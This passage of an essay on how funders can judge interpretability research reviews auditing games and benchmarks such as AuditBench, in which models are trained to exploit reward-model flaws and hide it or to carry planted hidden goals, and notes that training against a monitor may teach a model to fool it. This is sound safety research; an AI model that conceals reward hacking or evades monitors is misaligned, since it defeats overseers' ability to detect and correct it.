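Another test concerned how many neurons a model uses at a time. Goodfire's companion paper, by Curt Tigges and others, examined a model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 percent, raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. Larger models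 needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
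| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if every one of those neurons has a clear function, nobody can read a list of 286,000 of them to learn why a model chose one word. This is a more precise version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about length. It isn't decisive, because many of the neurons may make tiny contributions that a summary could group together, and a particular question about the model may involve only a few. Still, a high share of readable neurons doesn't guarantee that people can understand the network as a whole.

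Superposition may also hold in one part of a network but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. She thinks the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need probes, lenses or autoencoders for the stream.

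Cammarata's proposal revises the belt by bringing back one of the program's earliest assumptions, and it leaves the core untouched. It is theoretically progressive because it predicts that better architecture alone would make neurons readable at every size, which superposition gave no reason to expect. The prediction was not entirely new, though. Anthropic had found in 2022 that changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, increased the share of neurons that people could understand.

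The proposal has less empirical support so far, since the most striking figures come from Cammarata's own audits. inneratom-ai has announced a study that will test the 90 percent claim. Repeating the tasks on which sparse autoencoders failed, using a classifier built from a few readable neurons, would be even more informative. If that classifier also performed worse than a linear probe, the neurons might be of little practical use even if they are as clean as Cammarata says.

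## Indicators a funder of interpretability could track

Testing readable neurons against a linear probe would be an example of a proxy task, a measurable task on today's systems that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet, in this case catching dangerous behavior in future AI models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted proxy tasks after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. It chooses tasks by asking whether success would make people more confident that they were getting closer to the real goal.

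*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second argument. People most need interpretability tools when no other method can check the answer, such as when they want to know whether a model recognized a test without saying so. The best available evidence about a tool is therefore how well it does on similar questions with known answers. A tool that fails on those is unlikely to deserve trust on the harder ones.

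Each of the nine indicators below is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Suppose researchers build a lie detector and test it on conversations in which the model first writes "I should lie now." The detector could get a perfect score by spotting that sentence and still miss every model that lies without announcing it.

### Predictions registered before the test

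Someone with a good explanation of a model should predict its behavior better than someone without it. A funder can ask researchers to deposit dated predictions with probabilities, and then have someone else run the model. The funder can then track the researchers' skill score relative to a forecaster who has only read the conversation. If the score stays near zero, the explanations don't improve predictions beyond what reading the conversation allows.

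Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this sort. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B answered that a piece of code would produce numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually produces numbers from 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the mistake. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. Thousands of these investigations produced claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15.

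They then had Claude Opus 4.8 estimate the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it was given only the conversation. In others it could also query sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings.

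The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but did not detect that one caused the other. An explicit statement of cause appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behavior. The finding is more credible because Karvonen helped develop activation oracles, and all three co-authors helped develop natural language autoencoders. The finding doesn't cover steering, which the researchers excluded because changing a model's activity comes close to running the experiment.

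Researchers could game this indicator by predicting the obvious or by running the experiment before they register a prediction, so an outsider should choose the questions. Predictions about a model that nobody has trained yet are even harder to game. Ai2, the research institute that makes the open model Olmo, describes how Goodfire tries to predict, before a full training run, which behaviors the training will strengthen or suppress.

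### Wins over simple baselines

For each task a tool is supposed to help with, a funder can compare how well people do with the tool to how well they do by prompting the model, reading its answers or training a linear probe. In a healthy program, the tools beat these alternatives on more tasks each year, including tasks that the program's members didn't choose. Sparse autoencoders have mostly lost such comparisons when the task was known in advance.

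Some researchers reply that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. That claim can also be checked against a simple baseline, asking a good model for its guesses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the replies. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to settle this, but a funder could ask for the same comparison whenever a researcher presents a discovery.

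The easiest way to cheat is to tune the new method for months and the baseline for only an afternoon. Giving the baseline to someone who wants it to win, and letting them tune it, would prevent this.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden goal in a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores models' answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

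A game with four human teams can't show a trend, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) solved this by replacing the teams with an AI investigator. Its 56 models contain 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, with four versions of each. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

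| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| many conversations where the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| many replies whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods all used a second AI model to write varied prompts, and none of them looks inside the model under investigation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help in particular cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompting methods reached 15 in 16. In other cases the autoencoder found a relevant feature but the investigator failed to follow it up, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tool.

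The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A program could therefore improve its record by choosing easy models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives, so the organizers of a game should also fix that context in advance.

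Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces of a concept unrelated to the conversation, which a tool can flag. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its oracles were better than earlier interpretability tools at extracting planted secrets but did not help predict natural behavior.

A good sign would be investigators succeeding more often on new models that an outside group has made harder to audit. The organizers should include some models with no planted goal and penalize false alarms, since an investigator who can make ten guesses without penalty has no reason to withhold doubtful ones.

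### Scores on shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark lets different groups test their methods on the same problems. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) covers four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the components that matter for a task, and the other whether it can find where a model represents a particular quantity.

Suppose a model is adding 27 and 15, and researchers think they have found where it stores the carried 1. They can test this by replacing the activity there with the activity from when the model adds 21 and 14, which requires no carrying. If they are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

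Distributed alignment search, which uses examples to learn where the quantity is located, did best on the second part. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons. The benchmark paper also reports that newer methods were generally more effective, and takes this as evidence of real progress in the field.

Benchmark scores should rise on new tasks as well as published ones. If only the published scores rise, researchers are probably fitting their methods to the benchmark. Benchmark designers can counter this by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. A benchmark also needs questions with known answers, so it tends to test simple behaviors rather than the ones that worry people most.

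### Share of behavior explained

The share of a model's behavior that researchers can explain depends on what they count, though it seems like a natural measure of progress. Jacob Hilton's and Nick Cammarata's estimates differed so much mainly because they counted different things.

To test a single proposed mechanism, researchers can remove everything else from the network and measure how much of the performance remains. But an "explanation" that includes the whole network will always preserve all of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three requirements that researchers use to prevent this, though no mechanism can always meet all three. The mechanism should behave like the full model, it should still do so when researchers remove the same parts from both, and it should contain nothing unnecessary.

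A stricter approach, called compact proofs, uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. For example, suppose a small network picks the larger of two numbers between 0 and 999. Testing it on all million pairs could show that it is right 99.9 percent of the time, but not how it works. Someone who understood the mechanism might prove in a few thousand steps that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. The higher the guaranteed accuracy and the shorter the proof, the better the explanation. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

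A funder who tracks this indicator should ask for the share explained, the length of the explanation and the range of texts it covers. If the share rises only because explanations are getting longer or covering a narrower range of texts, the program isn't making progress.

### Sanity checks and replication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Both seemed credible until a third paper showed that each was partly right and that their experiments were not comparable.

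One cause of such conflicts is the choice of measure. Suppose a model is choosing between two words. One component raises the chance of the right word from 50 to 60 percent when the model is unsure, and another raises it from 98 to 99.5 percent when the model is nearly certain. The first looks more important if researchers compare probabilities (10 points against 1.5). But the model computes those probabilities from raw scores, and the second component widens the gap between the two words' scores by 1.40, compared with only 0.41 for the first. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore choose which component looks more important.

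A funder can take a program's ten best-known claims and count how many an independent group has retested and how many of those held up. Each method should also be tested on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing. Lan and colleagues recommend this check, along with tests on scrambled labels and on examples that the researchers didn't select. They also note that the field has no standard process for recording such checks, so nobody can say whether its replication rate is rising. Several of them work at Martian, an AI company, and they propose a platform for recording the checks.

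Sympathetic replicators and lenient checks would inflate the replication rate. The funder can help prevent this by paying the replicators directly and choosing which claims they test.

### Transfer to new models

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one model loses most of its practical value unless the method that produced it also works on the next. A funder can test this by having researchers settle on a method before a new model comes out, then run it on that model unchanged. If the method performs worse on each new model, or researchers have to start over each time, their knowledge isn't accumulating.

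*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) presents a promising approach. It builds a shared list of features from a panel of reference models, then looks for activity in a new model that the list can't reproduce. The study planted three odd goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert, in models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen. Suppressing the unexplained features completely removed the planted behavior. But the study fitted part of the method to each new model and trained a new autoencoder for each goal, so it only partly tested whether the method transfers.

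Results from AuditBench are less encouraging. Tools for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easier to audit, but made the investigator perform slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

### Cost per explanation

A funder could track the cost of one verified explanation, which is the equivalent of labor per neuron in connectomics. This cost should grow more slowly than the models do. There is some reason to hope it will, because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token.

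Tools that cover a whole model require a lot of storage and training. According to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for the Gemma 3 models. That is about 37 times the parameter count of the largest Gemma 3 model. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues paid only $1–2 per investigation, and a cheaper investigator cut this by more than 90 percent. But those investigations identify which part of a prompt caused a behavior, not how the network produced it.

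Cost is very easy to lower by producing worse explanations, so it is worth tracking only for explanations that have passed some other test.

### Use in real safety decisions

A funder can learn more by asking which decisions would have gone differently without an interpretability tool than by checking whether safety reports mention its results, since companies may describe a result without having acted on it. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example, because it exposed a misleading test result. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's model reports more often present interpretability findings with caveats about how far to trust them.

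OpenAI announced the largest new arrangement on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. Goodfire will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings, according to OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

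OpenAI and Goodfire both have commercial interests in the arrangement. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if the work looks successful, and OpenAI gains if people believe that outsiders are checking its models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the two companies discussed selling Goodfire to OpenAI while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches over the summer. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

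The size of the possible deal shows that a well-informed buyer expects the technology or the people behind it to be valuable, not that the technology works. Outsiders may also learn less from the arrangement than they had hoped. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the access given to the four organizations is much narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

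Goodhart's law also applies when developers use interpretability tools during training. If they train a model until a monitor stops detecting bad behavior, the model may learn to fool the monitor instead of behaving better. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire take this worry seriously in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. They say their own methods for shaping a model during training are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet, although they think the details of the method make a large difference. A funder should therefore ask whether developers trained the model against the same tool they later used to judge it safe.

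### Do good scores show understanding?

Some researchers object that such indicators reward people for controlling models rather than understanding them. For example, Lindsey's team steered Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how the model recognizes tests. A field that pursued only results like this might never find the general principles that would let people predict what new models will do. Newton could hardly have named a proxy task for mechanics before inventing it.

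Defenders of proxy tasks usually argue that these tasks can test understanding. Researchers who think they know how a mechanism works can derive a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if they were wrong, and then check it. Auditing games also reward teams for discovering facts about a model, whether or not they can change the model.

This reply is mostly right, but prediction alone isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. The models became about as accurate as Opus was from reading the conversation, but nobody learned how any of them worked. When the researchers instead trained models to explain their behavior in words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

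A fairer test of understanding is to give the explanation to someone who has never studied the model and see whether their predictions improve. A network that only predicts well can't pass this test because it provides no explanation.

### Grading the explanations themselves

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by more than a single score. They first require a valid mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, make testable predictions, and trace the steps from cause to effect. Steering a model, even successfully, doesn't provide such an explanation.

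They then grade valid explanations by a list of virtues taken from the philosophy of science, of which they consider three the most important:

- **Simplicity** can mean a short description, few parts or a short program. The authors leave open which is best.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they devised it. This is close to Lakatos's demand for confirmed new predictions.
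- An explanation is **hard to vary** if any small change makes it worse.

They score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the known data and subtracting a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose an explanation has a log probability of −10 and a complexity of 5, for a score of −15. Adding an exception to cover an awkward case improves the log probability to −9 but raises the complexity to 8. The score falls to −17, so the exception isn't worth adding. The Akaike criterion puts the same kind of penalty on adjustable parameters, and the score gives an exact meaning to Lakatos's complaint about ad hoc changes.

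Sparse autoencoders score moderately on this virtue. Some of their active features barely affect the model's behavior, so they act like adjustable parameters, and researchers can always add more. Explanations of individual mechanisms trace causes well but connect one mechanism with another poorly. Compact proofs rate best overall, though Jaburi's work on them may have biased that rating. They don't yet work for large models.

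The framework is more useful for comparing two explanations of the same behavior than for comparing whole programs, because people can disagree about each grade. A funder could have two outsiders independently grade a program's best explanations, using only the three main virtues, and check whether their grades agree.

### A scorecard for two methods

The table applies the nine indicators to sparse autoencoders and to probing and steering. Most entries rest on one or two results, so "flat" often means a method showed no clear advantage when tested.

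| Indicator | Sparse autoencoders | Probing and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Registered predictions | Flat: Karvonen and colleagues found no gain over reading the conversation | Unmeasured: the same test excluded steering |
| Wins over baselines | Flat: lost to linear probes, and did not beat steering on Sonnet 4.5 | Improving: steering exposed misbehavior that the model's answers had hidden |
| Auditing games | Worsening: helped human teams in 2025, but gave little benefit on AuditBench in 2026 | Flat: one kind of steering beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviors, but steering toward honesty did harm |
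| Shared benchmarks | Flat: no better than neurons on *MIB* | Unmeasured: the winning method is related to probing but isn't the same |
| Share explained | Improving: newer designs have less error at the same sparsity | Unmeasured: neither method attempts this |
| Checks and replication | Unmeasured: no standard record exists | Unmeasured: no standard record exists |
| Transfer | Flat: helped with some planted behaviors but not with natural ones | Flat: Lan and colleagues warn that steering can weaken on unfamiliar kinds of text |
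| Cost per explanation | Unmeasured: one large figure and no trend | Unmeasured: cheap to run, but nobody reports the cost per verified result |
| Use in decisions | Flat: suggested leads, but steering repaired the Sonnet 4.5 tests | Improving: corrected a misleading safety test |

Sparse autoencoders are improving only on the share explained, which is one of the easiest indicators to manipulate. Probing and steering look better, but five of their nine entries are unmeasured, so their lead depends heavily on the Sonnet 4.5 case. The game that sparse autoencoders helped win in 2025 also differed in many ways from the later ones, so "worsening" is a tentative judgment. A funder could fill several of the gaps cheaply, and paying an outside group to repeat ten well-known steering results would be a good start.

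Four indicators are hardest to fake because someone other than the researchers controls the question or the answer. They are predictions registered on questions an outsider chose, auditing games on fresh models, including some with nothing to find, replication by people the funder pays directly, and transfer to a model released after the researchers froze their method. Transfer may be the hardest to fake, since the researchers can't tune their method to a model that doesn't exist yet.

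## How long to wait, and how to fund under doubt

Even a complete scorecard for interpretability would not tell a funder how many years without progress to accept before stopping. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, thought Lakatos had no answer to this problem. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he pointed out that an apparent decline may be the beginning of a much longer advance, so a verdict of degeneration has practical force only with a time limit. But any limit is arbitrary, because "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had criticized simple versions of Popper's rule for condemning theories too early, and the same criticism applies to someone who waits ten years and then gives up.

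Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with advising people what to do about it. In his view, researchers may rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He therefore wanted the record of each rival program to be public at all times.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this leaves Lakatos open to the other half of Feyerabend's objection: a standard that can condemn a research program but never require anyone to stop working on it is hardly a standard. In his surviving letters to Feyerabend, Lakatos threatens to demolish him but gives no worked-out answer, and the encyclopedia still calls the problem open.

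Lakatos wrote that journal editors should refuse papers that merely restate a degenerating program's position or explain away the evidence against it, and that research foundations "should refuse money" to such programs. He added that these decisions take common sense and that there must be a way to appeal them.

For a funder, Lakatos is closer to the truth. No date can mark the point at which a program becomes hopeless, but a foundation can end a grant just by judging that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Lakatos's advice is too harsh if every funder follows it at once, though, because researchers in an expensive field can't do much without funding. Prout's followers could keep purifying chlorine with ordinary laboratory equipment, but connectomics researchers need an electron microscope.

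### Neural networks and the cost of stopping early

The best-known premature verdict was on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify its inputs. In 1969 *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved that there were things such networks could never learn.

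A single artificial neuron, for example, can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b, and the neuron fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

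A network with a middle layer solves this easily. One middle neuron detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers made networks more powerful, but nobody had a good way to train them. They reported their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgment an important research problem. The judgment turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized an efficient method for training the middle layers, which others had worked out earlier. In 2012, 43 years after *Perceptrons*, a large network trained this way won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

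A different verdict did more direct damage in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI to help it decide on grant requests. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics and, according to McCarthy in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

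Lighthill found real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study psychology and the brain, but thought that research on AI for its own sake had achieved little. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. It also notes that Lighthill's independence is in doubt, because the historian Jon Agar found that the council had strongly indicated to Lighthill what findings it expected. At the time, the main AI groups were asking for expensive American computers.

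The council published the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments from four other researchers. Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh, defended the work and asked for more money. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly as a tool for understanding the mind.

Lighthill's main target was the attempt to build intelligent robots, so the later success of neural networks doesn't directly refute him, although people often tell these two stories as one. The stories are connected through Hinton, who was a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh in the 1970s. He later had trouble finding money for his research in Britain and moved to the United States, where he did the work published in 1986.

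It is hard to say how much these verdicts delayed AI. No computer of the 1970s could have trained the network of 2012, and much of the research that Lighthill criticized had little to do with that network. Full funding throughout would probably have paid for a lot of work that led nowhere. But a few small grants would have cost little and might have kept more people like Hinton in the field. The story is famous because neural networks recovered. Nobody keeps a list of the programs that funders dropped and that never recovered, so we can't use this one case to estimate how often dropped programs recover.

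A funder in 1969 could still have noticed that Minsky and Papert had proved limits on single-layer networks but had only guessed that adding layers wouldn't help. The proof was a good reason to stop funding single-layer networks, but the guess was worth testing.

### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

Philosophers distinguish accepting a theory, which means relying on it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. Laudan relied on this distinction when he defended work on young programs that are improving fast. Around 1900 the American philosopher Charles Peirce argued that scientists should test an unlikely hypothesis early if the test takes little time or money.

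It can be reasonable to fund research that you don't believe in. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant doubts that the field's methods will solve the main problems of AI safety but still considers it a reasonable bet for some resources. This skeptic is happy to subsidize methods that can't yet compete with simpler ones, much as a government might support a young industry, as long as someone eventually compares them. Ideally, research should come with either measurable improvement on some task or a clear argument for why it will be useful later. The skeptic worries about work that has neither, but thinks that even some very speculative bets are worth making.

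Another reason to fund an unlikely program is that other people are already working on the likely one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of a very important molecule. If they all choose the more promising method, nobody tries the other, and the last chemists to join add very little.

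Suppose there are ten teams. Method A has a 60 percent chance of being workable, and method B has a 20 percent chance. If a method is workable, each team that uses it has a 30 percent chance of finding the structure, and otherwise it has none. With all ten teams on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58 percent

With eight teams on A and two on B, the chance of finding the answer is 61 percent. The ninth and tenth teams add more than 4 percentage points by working on B but would add less than 2 by working on A, because eight teams will very probably find the answer if A works at all.

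Kitcher argued that ambition can help produce this division of labor. A chemist who wants the credit may prefer B, since fewer people are competing there. A funder can produce the division deliberately, but has to look at what everyone else is funding, because the best use of the next grant may be a method the funder considers less likely to work.

The gain in this example is small, and it depends on A and B failing for different reasons. Funding two programs is less of a hedge than it seems if they share a doubtful assumption. For instance, linear probes and sparse autoencoders will both work less well if features are not directions in a network's activity.

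### Breakthroughs without a plan

In a comment on the announcement by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the Google DeepMind team's practice of choosing research by its likely impact on safety. He argued that curiosity drives many important discoveries and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest ones will matter. Darwin, for example, could not have foreseen how the theory of evolution would change the world, especially before he had the theory. Ngo thought that considering only plans likely to work within ten years would make such discoveries rarer.

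Nanda, Smith and colleagues anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research the field needs, but agree that some of the field should do it. Their argument is about what one more researcher should do. Many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, so the field probably has more of it than it should.

They also want limits on exploration. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if they see nothing promising. Researchers should set the period in advance and review the results when it ends, ideally with someone outside the project. Those who want to continue without having found a task that validates their ideas should set a second limit and not extend the project again. The team allows more time for slower research, such as designing new network architectures,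 and says the two weeks can be a time to check in rather than a deadline.

Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticizing. Ngo later said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He also said mechanistic interpretability was one of only about two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. So he and the team disagree more about how to choose and judge the research than about whether it deserves support.

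Ngo's argument relies on people whose curiosity led to discoveries. Newton also spent years on alchemy, presumably out of the same desire to uncover deep truths, and a funder who trusted his curiosity would have funded his alchemy as well as his physics. Nanda and colleagues' own announcement offers better evidence for Ngo. It reports that Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues consider the group unusually successful at this, but doubt that most researchers should copy it.

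Two weeks is far too short to judge a whole research program. The European weather center's method for estimating the state of the atmosphere took more than ten years to develop. But funders can borrow other parts of the team's rule, including a date fixed in advance, an outside opinion and a limit on extensions.

### A staged grant, worked through

In a staged grant, the funder pays for a small first stage and decides about a larger second one after a test. The stopping rule should specify the test, the passing score, who judges it and what happens after a failure. For interpretability, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a demanding test. Researchers pick a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add their explanation to the small model. The goal is to close 80 percent of the performance gap between the two models.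 The rules would have to forbid training the small model on the large one's answers, because that can be done without understanding how the large model does the task.

Suppose a funder thinks that a program has a 20 percent chance of being productive. Productive programs pass the stage test 70 percent of the time, and others pass 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 such programs, 20 are productive and 14 of those pass. Of the other 80, 16 pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the productive programs that pass by all those that pass:

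chance after a pass = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 = 47 percent

The other 70 programs fail, and 6 of them are productive, so the chance after a failure is 6/70, or about 9 percent.

Whether to fund the second stage depends on the stakes as well as these percentages. Suppose the stage costs $10 million. The funder should pay if the chance of a productive program, multiplied by its value, is more than $10 million.

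| Value of a productive program | Chance needed | After a pass (47%) | After a failure (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 67% | stop | stop |
| $30 million | 33% | continue | stop |
| $80 million | 12.5% | continue | stop |
| $500 million | 2% | continue | continue |

In the top and bottom rows the funder would do the same thing whatever the result, so the test isn't worth paying for. In the second row it is worth at most $1.2 million. Without the test, the funder would turn the program down and gain nothing. With it, the funder pays $10 million in 30 cases out of 100 and gets $30 million in 14 of those 30, an average gain of $1.2 million across all 100 cases.

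The funding decision depends on the alternatives as well as the stakes. After a pass, the $30 million program has an expected value of 0.47 × $30 million, or about $14 million. If another project would produce $15 million of value for the same $10 million, the funder should switch, even though the first program passed.

Stopping after one failure abandons 6 of the 20 productive programs, so Feyerabend could fairly ask why the funder shouldn't wait a little longer. Suppose another test costs $1 million and its result doesn't depend on the first one. A program that fails the first test and passes the second has a 25 percent chance of being productive. If a productive program is worth $30 million, that chance is too low to justify continuing, so the funder should stop after the first failure and not pay for the second test.

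At $80 million, 25 percent is enough, and a second test gains about $1.4 million on average after all costs. After two failures, the chance is only 3 percent. Passing a third test would raise it to only 11 percent, below the 12.5 percent needed, so the funder should stop after the second failure. This time limit still depends on estimates that people can dispute, but it is not arbitrary.

The most important of these estimates is how often unproductive programs pass. If they pass 50 percent of the time instead of 20, a pass raises the chance that a program is productive only from 20 to 26 percent. Applicants benefit from proposing easy tests, and few funders have good records of how earlier programs did on their tests. Repeated tests may also share a flaw, which would make a second failure weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. A funder should try several plausible sets of numbers and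 be wary of a decision that changes with small adjustments.

### Tests that rivals accept, and money without a test

When two programs disagree about something measurable, their members can design the stage test together. They should write down what each side predicts and what each will conclude from every likely result. The two sides in the Nutrition Science Initiative's ward study apparently didn't write down what they would conclude.

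Even a careful agreement on what each theory predicts may not change anyone's mind. With money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, advocates of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on conflicting predictions, and a large team tested them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but the leading advocates on both sides kept their views. The funder still benefited, because outsiders could see which predictions had failed without relying on either side's account. Funders therefore do better to tie the next payment to the test result than to whether the losers admit defeat.

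Some research is too young for any such test, and a funder who always required one would rarely pay for a new idea. The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the budget for exploratory projects, which then compete only with one another. There is no good formula for the size of this share. In the example above, two of the ten teams used the less likely method, but different numbers would have given a different split.

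Applicants for this money shouldn't have to explain how their work will eventually be useful, but they should have to show at the end that they found something real. Nanda, Smith and colleagues let exploratory researchers choose a task after they have their insight, as long as the insight makes a difference to the task. Success on a task chosen this way is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance, since the researchers can look for a task that suits them, but it is enough to justify a small staged grant with a test fixed beforehand.
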